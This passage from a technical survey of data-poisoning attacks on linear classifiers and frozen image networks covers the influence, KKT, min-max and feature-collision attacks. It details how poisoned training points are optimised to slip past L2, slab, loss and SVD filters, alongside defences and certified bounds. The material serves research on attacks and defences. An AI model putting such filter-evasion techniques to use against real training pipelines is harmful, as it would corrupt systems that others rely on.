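Gradient steps produce fractional word counts, but an email contains each word a whole number of times. Following earlier work, Koh and colleagues optimize fractional counts and then round them at random. A count of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, so the average stays at 2.3.

Random rounding scatters the copies, because each one rounds differently. The attacker therefore makes fewer rounded emails and includes each of them two or three times. Rounding also moves points away from the class centre, sometimes far enough to fail the L2 filter. For example, a vector of 100 words with a count of 0.1 each has a squared length of $100\times0.01=1$. After rounding, about ten of the counts are 1 and the rest are 0, so the squared length is about 10. If the class centre is near zero, the point is now about three times as far from it.

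An earlier solution was to use a stricter threshold during optimization, which costs the attacker some of the feasible set. Koh and colleagues instead limit the expected squared distance after rounding. The expected square of a rounded count is

$$f(x_i)=\max_{k=0,1,2,\dots}\big[(2k+1)\,x_i-k(k+1)\big],$$

which equals $x_i^2$ at whole numbers and runs in straight lines between them. At 0.1 it is 0.1, and at 1.5 it is 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. The limit on the poisoned point is then

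$$\sum_i f(x_i)-2\,\mu_y^\top x+\|\mu_y\|_2^2\;\le\;\tau_y^2 .$$

Because $f$ is a maximum of linear functions, this condition is equivalent to linear inequalities, which a linear program can handle. The condition limits only the average over many roundings, so an individual rounded email may still fail the filter. In practice, the linear inequalities tended to produce counts that were already nearly whole, so rounding changed them less.

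### Results on email and images

Koh and colleagues attacked a linear SVM with a squared penalty. They designed each attack to pass all the filters but tested it against one filter at a time, and they counted it as successful only if it raised the test error under every filter. The attacker refitted the filter after each round. Besides Enron and the handwritten 1s and 7s, they used Dogfish, a set of dog and fish pictures that a neural network had converted into 2,048 numbers each.

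| Dataset | Clean training points | Features | Test error, clean | Test error, $\epsilon=1\%$ | Test error, $\epsilon=3\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 3% | 13% | 21% or 23% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change | little change |

The Enron figure at 3% is uncertain because the 2018 paper gives 21% in the text and 23% in the caption of the corresponding graph. The attack reached 18.3% when the filter was not refitted. At $\epsilon=1\%$, the attacker adds 41 emails, and the victim makes about 100 more mistakes on 1,035 test emails.

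The attack had little effect on the digits dataset, which agrees with an earlier proof that the L2 and slab filters together protect this dataset at low poisoning fractions. The same work gives a weaker guarantee for Dogfish and none for Enron. Koh and colleagues speculate that high dimension and poor separation between the classes make a dataset easier to poison, but three datasets are too few to test this.

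Koh and colleagues tested which improvements mattered by removing them from the Enron attack. Without the linear conditions for rounding, the test error fell by a few percentage points. The basic attack, which also optimizes every poisoned point separately, never raised the error above 10%. According to the journal version, which gives 11%, the basic attack's points satisfy the L2 and slab filters but lie far apart, and the loss and SVD filters remove many of them. In the 2018 paper, the basic attack also lacks the smoothed hinge loss, whereas the journal version uses it in both attacks. The gain of roughly ten percentage points at $\epsilon=3\%$ in the 2018 comparison may therefore not come only from concentrating the poisoned points.

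The filters differed greatly in how much they helped the victim:

- The L2 filter was essential. Without any limit on distance, an attacker can change the model arbitrarily.
- The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset. At $\epsilon=1\%$, removing it let the error reach 4% on the digits and 8% on Dogfish.
- The loss filter lowered the error by a few points on Enron, partly because of rounding. If a word has a large weight in the model, rounding its count from 0.01 up to 1 can give the email a high loss.
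- The SVD and nearest-neighbour filters added nothing against the concentrated attack.

A filter's usefulness depends on the attack. The SVD filter failed against the improved attack, but it was useful against the scattered points of the basic version, so it can still help against an attacker who ignores filters.

### How much the attacker has to know

The attacker in these experiments has the full knowledge described earlier, including the strength of the victim's penalty. The victim chose that penalty by cross-validation on clean data, which a real victim does not have. To test how much the attack depends on knowing the test set, the journal version had the attacker optimize the loss on the clean training data instead. The error that the influence attack caused on Enron fell from 18.3% to 10.9%. Koh and colleagues conclude that the attack overfits to the test set, which is plausible because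 it adjusts thousands of word counts to do as much damage as possible on 1,035 particular emails. The error fell less for two other attacks in the paper, which use the test set mainly to choose decoy parameters (from 22.6% to 16.5% and from 23.7% to 19.0%).

An error of 10.9% is still more than three times the clean error. Koh and colleagues make two predictions that they did not test. They expect an attacker with a separate validation sample from the same source to do better, though not quite as well as with the real test set. They also expect a substitute for the clean training data to work well if the dataset is large, because the clean data affect the attack mainly through an average gradient.

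When the defender trains the model differently than the attacker expects, the attack suffers mainly because the loss filter removes more of the poisoned points. This happened in the transfer tests with a different loss function, and it can also happen when the defender uses a stronger regularization penalty. Koh and colleagues advise attackers to leave a margin by choosing points whose loss is well below the likely threshold, but the influence attack does not directly control that loss.

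The attack also relies on nobody reading the data. Its filters are statistical rules, and word counts that pass all of them need not correspond to any grammatical sentence. The poisoned emails can also carry labels a human would call wrong. Koh and colleagues justify the assumption that nobody reads the data by considering datasets too large to inspect by hand, but Enron has only 4,137 training emails. At $\epsilon=3\%$, a random sample of 100 emails would contain about three poisoned ones, and a reader who noticed them could look for others like them. The experiment therefore measures the strength of automatic filters and probably overstates the danger to a dataset of this size whose owner checks a sample.

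### Defenders' responses

Koh and colleagues point out that even a detector with a perfect model of the clean data would leave room for attack, and give Gaussian data as an example. Suppose that a dataset has 5,116 independent Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A typical clean point differs from the mean by about one unit in each feature, so its total distance from the mean is about $\sqrt{5116}\approx72$ units. All directions are equally likely, so a point 72 units away in a direction that the attacker chooses is individually as plausible as a clean one. If the attacker adds 3% of such points in the same direction, the mean of the data moves by about 2 units. With 784 features, it would move by about 0.8.

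The victim could also train by looking for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. On Enron with 124 poisoned emails, the best classifier for the clean emails makes at most 124 mistakes on the poisoned ones. The victim's classifier makes no more mistakes in total than that classifier, so it can misclassify at most 124 more clean emails, or 3% of them. The hinge loss gives no such guarantee, because a single badly misclassified point can have a very large loss. However, finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in general, and a bounded loss that approximates the number of mistakes would be non-convex, so an attacker might push training into a bad local minimum.

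In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018) propose a defence that repeatedly trains a model and removes points whose gradients are outliers. Besides the ordinary training, it only needs to compute the top singular vector of one matrix. On a spam dataset with 1% corrupted data, it reached a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences and 3% without corruption. Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove guarantees for the method. Koh and colleagues considered it promising and suggested that someone should attack it directly.

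*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) found that Sever, TRIM and Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors, all failed against poisoned points constrained to resemble the clean data. With enough poisoned points, the fitted model no longer reflects the clean data, and clean points can have larger errors than poisoned ones. Some defences also require the number of points to reject to be set in advance, but the paper's own defence, BayesClean, does not. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of uncertainty around each prediction, and rejects points outside that range.

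*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the weakness of filters to their assumption that poisoned points lie far from clean ones. It lists training methods that do not need this assumption, including heavy data augmentation, adding random noise to inputs, averaging the predictions of several models and limiting the size of each gradient. Koh and colleagues have doubts about training several models on different subsets of the data, because they regard it as a variant of the loss filter, which an attacker can target, and because it requires many more training runs.

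A defender with additional information has better options. Some defenders record when each training point arrived, assuming that an attack takes place within a short period. Others keep a small set of trusted data. The RONI defence ("reject on negative impact") trains a model on the trusted data with and without each new point, and rejects the point if the model changes significantly. A nearest-neighbour filter can also measure distances only to trusted points, so that an attacker gains nothing by placing many copies of a point close together. But trusted data can be expensive, and a defender who has a lot of it can train on that alone. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop an attacker without also rejecting unusual clean points.

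*SAGE* (2026) is a recent defence of this type. After the attack, the defender inspects a small sample of the training data, marks each example as clean or poisoned, and uses a separate, unpoisoned network to compare the rest of the data with that sample. An attacker could try to make poisoned points less similar to the known poisoned examples or more similar to the known clean ones, but this is difficult without knowing which examples the defender has checked. *SAGE* does not claim to be safe against an attacker who does know, and it leaves experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

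## Choosing the parameters first and the data second

The influence attack is slow because it must retrain the model and solve for $s$ again after every change to the data. Koh and colleagues avoid most of this work by reversing the order. They first pick the decoy parameters that the victim should learn, then look for poisoned points that make training produce them. Good decoys have a high test error but still fit the clean data fairly well, because a few poisoned points cannot move the victim to parameters that fit the clean data badly.

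### Cancelling the gradient of the clean data

Let $\theta_d$ be the decoy parameters and $g_c$ the average loss gradient of the $n$ clean points at $\theta_d$. This vector does not depend on the poisoned points, so the attacker computes it once. For a strictly convex training loss, the victim learns $\theta_d$ exactly when the gradient of the whole training loss is zero there. Multiplied by $1+\epsilon$, because the enlarged training set has $(1+\epsilon)n$ points, the condition is

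$$g_c+(1+\epsilon)\lambda\theta_d+\frac1n\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_d;\tilde x,\tilde y)=0 .$$

The gradients of the poisoned points must therefore cancel the first two terms. Checking a candidate set requires only first derivatives at one known $\theta$, so the attacker can search without computing the inverse Hessian or retraining the model at each step. Koh and colleagues call this the KKT attack, after the optimality conditions that Mei and Zhu had also used. Gradient canceling, a later attack on neural networks, relies on the same condition.

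In the one-parameter example with clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ and no penalty, suppose the attacker wants a slope of 0. At $\theta=0$, the gradients of the clean points add up to $-5$, and a poisoned point $(x,-1)$ has gradient $x$. The attacker sets $x=5$ to cancel the clean gradients, and training then produces a slope of 0.

The attacker can also choose a decoy that the poisoned data cannot produce. At $\theta=-1$ the clean gradients add up to $-10$, while the gradient of the poisoned point is $x-x^2$, which never exceeds 0.25, so it cannot cancel them. When no exact solution exists, the attacker minimizes the squared length of the left side of the condition. Here the minimum is at $x=0.5$, and training with that point gives a slope of 0.857, which hardly damages the model. Koh and colleagues nevertheless found that aiming for an ambitious decoy and missing it sometimes did more harm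 than reaching a modest one exactly.

For an SVM, the search becomes a convex problem. A poisoned point that violates the margin has the gradient $-\tilde y\tilde x$, which is linear in its features, and two distinct points are enough. If the attacker adds $\epsilon_+n$ copies of $x_+$ with label $+1$ and $\epsilon_-n$ copies of $x_-$ with label $-1$, the problem is

$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-}\;\big\|g_c+(1+\epsilon)\lambda\theta_d-\epsilon_+x_++\epsilon_-x_-\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_d^\top x_+\le1,\;\;\theta_d^\top x_-\ge-1,$$

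with both points in the feasible set. The two inequalities keep the points on the sloping part of the hinge loss. (Koh and colleagues print $\lambda$ without the factor $1+\epsilon$, which changes that term by at most 3%.) For fixed $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ and a convex feasible set, a standard solver finds the global minimum. Koh and colleagues tried seven splits between the labels, from all positive to all negative, and kept the one with the highest test error.

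Decoy parameters also help the attacker evade the loss filter, which the influence attack could evade only with some luck. If the attack works, the victim's model will be close to $\theta_d$, so the attacker can compute each poisoned point's loss under $\theta_d$ in advance and require it to stay below the filter's threshold. For the hinge loss, this adds one linear inequality per point.

### Finding decoys by flipping labels

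Koh and colleagues obtain decoys by training on wrong labels. They train a model $\theta_c$ on the clean data, pick test points on which it has a high loss, flip their labels, add several copies of each to the clean data and train again. The second model, $\theta_d$, has learned wrong answers for part of the test set. It also cannot fit the clean data much worse than $\theta_c$ does. Let $S_c(\theta)$ be the total loss on the clean data and $S_f(\theta)$ the total loss on the flipped points. Leaving the penalty aside, $\theta_d$ minimizes the sum of the two, and losses are never negative, so

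$$S_c(\theta_d)\;\le\;S_c(\theta_d)+S_f(\theta_d)\;\le\;S_c(\theta_c)+S_f(\theta_c).$$

The last term is small if the clean model already predicts the flipped labels, which is likely for points it misclassified before the flip. With 4,137 clean emails and 50 flipped copies whose average loss is 0.5, the average clean loss rises by at most $25/4137\approx0.006$. In its account of the experiments, the paper instead describes selecting test points whose flipped labels have a high loss. The inequality still holds for those points, but the bound is looser.

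Koh and colleagues generated 99 candidate decoys for Enron by varying the threshold and the number of copies. They dropped every candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, then ran the attack on each of the remaining 48. The heuristic does not account for filters, so a decoy may be unreachable once the victim filters its data.

At $\epsilon=3\%$, the KKT attack raised the test error on Enron to 22.5%, compared with 18.3% for the influence attack. The attacker did not refit the filters in either case. On IMDB, the film review dataset that was too large for the influence attack, the error rose from 12% to 27.8%. The KKT attack reached 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while the influence attack took 286 minutes with a graphics card. These timings come from one dataset and one pair of implementations, but a ratio of more than 600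 leaves little doubt that the KKT attack is faster.

### Replacing test loss with training loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed the bilevel structure in another way, by replacing the test loss in the attacker's objective. If the test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data and the training set is large, the test loss is close to the average clean training loss. Adding the loss of the poisoned points can only increase this quantity. The attacker can therefore aim at

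$$V(\theta,D_p)=\frac1n\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p}\ell(\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)\Big],$$

which is the function that the victim minimizes. (Steinhardt and colleagues limit the length of $\theta$ instead of adding a penalty.) The result is a saddle-point problem, $\max_{D_p}\min_\theta V$, in which both sides act on the same function.

Swapping the maximum and the minimum can only increase the value. For a fixed $\theta$, the worst poisoned set consists of copies of the single feasible point with the highest loss, so

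$$\max_{D_p\subset\mathcal F}\,\min_\theta V(\theta,D_p)\;\le\;\min_\theta U(\theta),\qquad U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The algorithm runs for $\epsilon n$ rounds. In each round, it finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current $\theta$, adds that point to the attack, and updates $\theta$ with a descent step on $U$. For a linear model, the highest-loss point is the one with the smallest $y\theta^\top x$. If the region the filters allow is convex, finding this point requires solving one convex problem per label.

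This basic min-max attack works poorly when $\epsilon$ is small. $V$ also rises when the poisoned points have a high loss, so the attacker may add points that the victim fails to fit. The loss on clean data then stays low, and the loss filter removes the poisoned points. On Enron the attack reached an error of only 10.0% against that filter, even with the improved rounding of word counts. Koh and colleagues fixed the attack by allowing only points with a loss of at most 0.25 under the decoy parameters. The attacker then adds points that the current model fits badly and the decoy fits well, which pulls the victim towards the decoy.

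With this change, the error reached 23.7% on Enron and 29.2% on IMDB. The attack took 28 minutes to process its first decoy on Enron, much slower than the KKT attack but about ten times faster than the influence attack. It also chooses each point's label as it goes, so the attacker does not have to search over splits between classes, which becomes infeasible with many classes. On all ten handwritten digits, the min-max attack with 3% poisoned data raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

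### A certified upper bound on the damage

$U(\theta)$ also helps defenders, because for every $\theta$ it bounds the loss that any attack inside the feasible set can cause, including unknown attacks. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound on the average hinge loss is also a bound on the error. Suppose that some $\theta$ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and that no feasible point has a loss above 2. At $\epsilon=3\%$ the bound is $0.03+0.03\times2=0.09$, which limits the error to about 9%. If the filters admit points with a loss of 30, the bound rises to 0.93 and is nearly useless.

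Training on the points that the algorithm collects gives a lower bound, which is the loss those points cause. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the two bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, its extra loss per round compared with the best fixed $\theta$ in hindsight. For suitable algorithms, the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, so on a large dataset the attack is nearly the best possible for $V$.

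The step from $V$ to the actual test loss assumes that clean training loss is close to test loss and that the filters do not remove clean points that matter. The second assumption is less plausible for the thresholds Steinhardt and colleagues use to illustrate their filters, which discard 30% of the clean data, than for those of Koh and colleagues, which discard 5%. The loss must also be convex. Since the calculation uses the clean data, it can help to assess a defence at the design stage but cannot guarantee the safety of a deployed model.

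Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an idealized victim that uses the L2 and slab filters with the true class centres, which no attacker can move. Even with 30% poisoned data, they certified an error of at most 7% on the handwritten 1s and 7s and at most 10% on Dogfish. No attack they tried raised the error above 4%. Gradient ascent on the test loss did clearly worse than their own attack, apparently because it got stuck in local optima. But on IMDB, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the ideal filters.

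The difference comes from the geometry of the data. The average 1 and the average 7 are far apart compared with the variation within each class. A poisoned point labelled 1 has to stay near the 1s along the line between the centres, so it cannot look much like a 7, and a good model has only a modest loss on it. In IMDB, the class centres are close together, and the tens of thousands of mostly irrelevant word counts give the attacker many ways to alter a point that the filters still allow.

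Real victims estimate the class centres from poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues exploited this in the attack that raised the error on the 1s and 7s by 39 points at $\epsilon=30\%$. They put almost all the poisoned points in one place, which dragged a class centre towards them. This rotated the slab, so the poisoned points could lie far beyond the other class. On Dogfish, the same method raised the error from 1% to 22%. With at most 5% poisoned data, the centres move too little for the attack to work, and the worst-case training loss on the digits was 0.12. From that loss alone, the error could be as high as 12%, so the certificate is much looser than the experimental results, in which 3% poisoned data barely changed the error.

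### Convergence to a chosen model

Neither decoy attack guarantees that training will end near the decoy. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, give such a guarantee for an attack that adds one point at a time. In each round, the attacker trains a model $\theta_t$ on the clean data and the poisoned points collected so far. The next poisoned point is the one that maximizes $\ell(\theta_t;x,y)-\ell(\theta_d;x,y)$, where $\theta_d$ is now the target model. After at most $T$ rounds, this largest loss difference is no more than

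$$\frac{\alpha(T)+S_c(\theta_d)-S_c(\theta_c)}{\gamma\,T},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the target and $\alpha(T)$ is again a regret. For a convex loss with bounded slope and a strongly convex penalty, $\alpha(T)$ grows only as $\log T$. The trained model therefore approaches any target that some set of training data could produce. The bound is smaller for a target with a low loss on the clean data, which supports Koh and colleagues' way of selecting decoys.

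Suya and colleagues also derive a minimum number of poisoned points. The victim learns $\theta_d$ only if no other $\theta$ has a lower total loss. If $\theta$ fits the clean data better, the poisoned points have to make up the difference, and each of them can contribute at most the largest loss gap between the two models. Without a penalty, the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{S_c(\theta_d)-S_c(\theta)}{\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_d;x,y)\big]}$$

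points, whichever $\theta$ one chooses for the comparison. In the one-parameter example, suppose that poisoned points have the label $-1$ and features between $-3$ and $3$, and that the target slope is 0. Comparing it with the clean slope of 1 gives $2.5/7.5$, or a third of a point. Slopes closer to the target give stronger bounds that approach $5/3$, so the attacker needs two points. Two points at $x=2.5$ do produce a slope of 0. Suya and colleagues likewise evaluate the formula at every intermediate model that their attack trains and keep the largest value.

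They tested the method without filters. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income, the attacker wanted an SVM to classify a particular group of low-income people as high-income. This took 1,866 poisoned points for one group, and the lower bound on the number needed was 1,667, so the attack was close to optimal. Making an SVM misclassify about 5% of the handwritten 1s and 7s took 1,737 points, or 13% of the clean data, with a lower bound of 874. On Dogfish, 32 points, or 1.8% of the clean data, were enough for an error of about 10%. Each lower bound applies to only one target model, and another model with the same error might take fewer points to reach.

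Against SVMs, the KKT attack raised the overall test error about as much as the new attack did. It failed against logistic regression because its search is no longer convex there. For the most ambitious target on Dogfish, the logistic regression model's accuracy was 99.5% under the KKT attack and 72.5% under the new one. The new attack requires a training run for every poisoned point. Adding two copies of the point per round roughly halved the time on the digits and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7%.

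### Which datasets resist

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang et al., 2023) compares the influence, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks at $\epsilon=3\%$ against linear models without filters. The four attacks usually did similar damage on a given dataset, but the damage differed greatly between datasets. This suggests that the data matter more than the choice among these attacks, though all four could be weaker than the optimal attack.

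To explain the differences, Suya and colleagues project the data onto the weight vector of the clean model. They measure the distance between the two class means, the standard deviation within the classes, and the range that the attacker's permitted points cover. The table shows their results for the SVM.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error | Class distance / standard deviation | Class distance / attacker's range |
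|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without 3% of its borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A dataset's clean error does not predict its vulnerability to poisoning. Adult is hard to classify but resists poisoning, while the trimmed version of Enron is easy to classify and very vulnerable. For Adult, the two ratios match the increase in error only if Suya and colleagues leave out the test points the clean model already misclassifies.

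Their theory supports this. Evaluating $U$ at the clean model shows that the error after any attack is at most the clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times the loss of a point that is wrong by the attacker's full range. Another result gives the exact optimal attack for two bell-shaped classes on a line with equal spread $\sigma$ and a classifier that can only shift its threshold or reverse its direction. The best attack puts every poisoned point at one end of the permitted range, with the wrong label. If the budget and the range are large enough, the classifier reverses, and a clean error of 2% becomes 98%. Otherwise only the threshold moves. If it moves by half of $\sigma$, the error rises from 2.3% to 3.7% when the class means are $4\sigma$ apart, and from 15.9% to 18.8% when they are $2\sigma$ apart.

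Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, based on seven datasets that include two versions of Enron and three pairs of digits. But one of their experiments changes the attacker's range without changing the data. On Enron, the L2 and slab filters raised the ratio of class distance to attacker's range from 0.01 to 0.11 and left the other ratio at 1.18. The error after the attack fell from 34.8% to 28.8%. The filters seem to work by narrowing the range, though on Enron this was far from enough to stop the attack.

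### Whether linear victims need the bilevel problem at all

The decoy attacks still involve optimization over the victim's loss. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) does not use a victim model. The attacker chooses a class, looks for the place where its examples are densest, and puts a point with a different label there. The density estimate is an average of bell-shaped bumps centred on examples of that class from a separate sample, so the attacker needs neither the training set nor the victim's parameters. To reduce the number of unknowns, the attacker writes each poisoned point as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples and optimizes only the weights.

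In a two-dimensional illustration by Cinà and colleagues, the solution of the bilevel problem puts the poisoning point in a far corner of the permitted region, while the heuristic puts it elsewhere. The heuristic's point still causes harm, because a linear model cannot separate two classes that occupy the same place. Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with gradient attacks on SVMs and logistic regression, using pairs of handwritten digits with 400 training images and pairs of photograph classes with 300. They report that on the digits the heuristic did comparable damage, or more when the victim had weak regularization, with much less computation.

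This comparison is inconclusive because the training sets were tiny, the attacker's share of the data reached 20% in the timing tests, and the rivals were earlier gradient attacks that can get stuck in local optima. The heuristic also does not account for filters. On well-separated data, the slab filter is designed to remove points in the middle of the wrong class. The result does show that a small undefended linear model is easy to damage without solving the bilevel problem, so a gradient attack should at least beat this heuristic before anyone credits its success to the gradient.

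The gradient of the test loss is therefore seldom the best tool for indiscriminate attacks on linear models, but it keeps an advantage when the shortcuts do not apply. The min-max attack uses training loss as a stand-in for test loss, which makes no sense if the attacker wants one particular email to get through. The KKT attack can serve such a goal, but it needs decoy parameters that misclassify the email and that poisoned points can produce, and its fast form requires the hinge loss and a convex feasible set. The min-max attack works with a non-convex set as long as the attacker can find the point with the highest loss. An attacker with a targeted goal and a non-convex feasible set cannot rely on either shortcut but can still use the influence attack, although it may stop at a poor local optimum.

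Attackers who may only alter existing images slightly, without changing their labels, also have reason to use the gradient. They cannot place points wherever a decoy requires, and they need to know which small change to each image does the most harm.

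## Clean-label image poisoning when only the last layer is trained

In a clean-label attack, every altered image has the label a person would give it, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, imagine an attacker who posts altered photographs on the web and waits for someone to collect them and label them correctly.

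Label flipping instead leaves the images unchanged and gives them false labels. An attacker who controls labels can easily make the victim misclassify one test image by adding it to the training set with a false label, which the victim then memorizes. But anyone who checks the labels can catch this. Some backdoor attacks also keep the training labels correct, but the attacks described here need no trigger and target chosen test images.

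### Logistic regression on top of a fixed network

Koh and Liang attacked Inception v3, a network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. They froze every layer except the last and trained that one to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each from the public ImageNet collection. Training only the last layer is a common way to build a classifier from few images.

The frozen layers turn the pixels $u$ of an image into a vector $\phi(u)$ of 2,048 numbers. Their weights never change, so training the last layer amounts to fitting a logistic regression to these vectors. The attacker can use the earlier formula for logistic regression, with $\phi(u)$ in place of the features, and then apply the chain rule once more to reach the pixels:

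$$\mathcal I_{\text{pert}}(u)=J^\top\,\mathcal I_{\text{pert}}(\phi(u)).$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the 2,048 features with respect to the pixels. For a $299\times299$ colour image it has about 550 million entries, but the attacker never needs to compute the full matrix, because one backward pass through the network gives its product with $\mathcal I_{\text{pert}}(\phi(u))$.

The gradient therefore passes through the whole deep network, but the inverse Hessian in the earlier formula involves only the last layer's weights. With a penalty $\lambda>0$, this layer's training loss is smooth, with a single minimum and an invertible Hessian, as the derivation requires. The penalty is needed because 1,800 images cannot determine 2,048 weights without one. Inception's own training loss is not convex, but the victim never minimizes it, so the derivation still applies.

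### Changes smaller than the rounding error

Koh and Liang start from an ordinary training image and repeat

$$\tilde u\leftarrow\Pi\big(\tilde u+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\mathcal I_{\text{pert}}(\tilde u))\big),$$

retraining the last layer after each step. The sign replaces every entry of the gradient with $+1$ or $-1$, so all pixels move by the same amount $\alpha$. If no pixel may move further than some limit, this is the best use of the limit according to the linear estimate, since even a pixel with a small gradient contributes something.

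The projection $\Pi$ keeps the image within rounding error of the original. An image file usually stores each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255 (8 bits), but the network calculates with fractions, so a value of 128 may move anywhere between 127.5 and 128.5 and still round to 128. Koh and Liang used a step size of $\alpha=0.02$ and 100 steps. If they scaled the pixels to between $-1$ and $1$, as is usual for Inception, adjacent levels are only 0.008 apart, so each step pushed every value to one end of its interval.

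Before the attack, the model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked these 591 one at a time, each with its own altered training set:

| Training images altered (of 1,800) | Test predictions flipped (of 591) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 335 (57%) |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | 590 |

The last row means that the attacker can make the model misclassify almost any single test image by altering ten training images chosen for that test image, not that ten altered images ruin the classifier.

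They also attacked several test images at once by increasing the images' average loss. The targets were 30 photographs of Koh's dog in various poses and places, and altering one training image flipped the predictions on 16 of them. The attack was optimized and evaluated on the same 30 photographs, so it may work less well on new photographs of the dog.

Targets differ in how hard they are to attack. One altered image was enough for 57% of them, but the attack failed on one target even with ten. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that average success over randomly chosen targets hides such differences. They propose testing attacks on the hardest targets and having defenders protect the easiest ones. One of their measures of difficulty, which requires only the clean model, is the size of the smallest single gradient step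 on the weights that makes the model give the target the attacker's label.

The experiment keeps the pixel changes so small that saving an altered image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round every pixel back to its original value and undo the attack. The attacker would have to supply the images as fractional numbers, which someone who only posts photographs online cannot do. The attacker also knew the frozen network, the training images and the exact test image. The experiment shows how sensitive such a classifier can be to its training data, but the attack is not a practical way to poison one.

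### Why such small changes matter

Koh and Liang's alterations moved an image in pixel space by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. They moved it in Inception's feature space by about the average distance measured in that space.

The large number of pixels helps explain this. Suppose a feature were a weighted sum of the image's 268,203 pixel values ($299\times299\times3$), with weights of equal size and mixed signs. Moving every value by $r$ in the helpful direction would change the feature by $268{,}203\,r$ times the size of a weight. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically changing the feature by only about $518\,r$ times the size of a weight. Real features are not linear in the pixels, but over small steps the changes add up in the same way.

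The attack moved training images in directions in which the other training images vary little. A single image can change the weights considerably in such a direction, and the model overfits to it. The model then misclassifies the test image if that image's features have a large enough component in the same direction.

Ambiguous or mislabelled images were the best to alter, because the model fits them badly. The image that flipped the predictions on 16 dog photographs contained both a dog and a fish. The model gave this image's label a probability of 77%, the lowest in the training set, and the next lowest was 90%. The factor $\sigma(-y\theta^\top\phi)$ in the influence formula was therefore 0.23 for this image, compared with 0.01 for an image classified with 99% confidence.

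Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training images, but they did not test this. The formula supports their expectation, because each image then has less weight and the data constrain more directions. They also noted that a defender might detect the altered images from their features instead of their pixels.

### Feature collision

A year later, Shafahi and colleagues attacked the same kind of classifier without influence functions. The attacker chooses a target image $t$, say a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class that the model should wrongly assign to it, say a dog. The poisoned image is the solution of

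$$\min_u\;\|\phi(u)-\phi(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|u-b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term makes the network represent the image almost as it represents the fish, and the second keeps the image looking like the dog, so a person correctly labels it "dog". The victim then trains the last layer to classify a point next to the fish as a dog, which usually moves the boundary far enough to put the fish on the dog side too. For a linear classifier, the attack is certain to succeed if, after training, the poisoned point is on the dog side and closer to the fish than to the boundary.

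The algorithm alternates a gradient step that reduces the image's distance to the target in feature space with a step that pulls the image back towards the base. It needs no Hessian or retraining, so it takes less compute than Koh and Liang's attack. It also requires less knowledge, because the attacker needs the frozen network but not the victim's training data.

Shafahi and colleagues added one such image to 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, while test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. They explain that the attack always succeeded because the model had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including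 the poisoned one. They add that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. With cats as a third class and 2,700 clean training images, the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets they tried, but this model also had more weights (6,144) than training images.

Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with Koh and Liang's 57%, but the two attacks worked under different limits. Shafahi and colleagues added an image to the training set, whereas Koh and Liang altered one that was already there. Shafahi and colleagues also report 100% success when no pixel changed by more than two levels out of 255. They attribute this limit to Koh and Liang, whose own limit was half a level. The wider limit allows changes that can survive in an ordinary image file. The results show that feature collision works very well against a known frozen network, but the comparison does not measure how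 much better it is than the influence-based attack.

### The convex polytope

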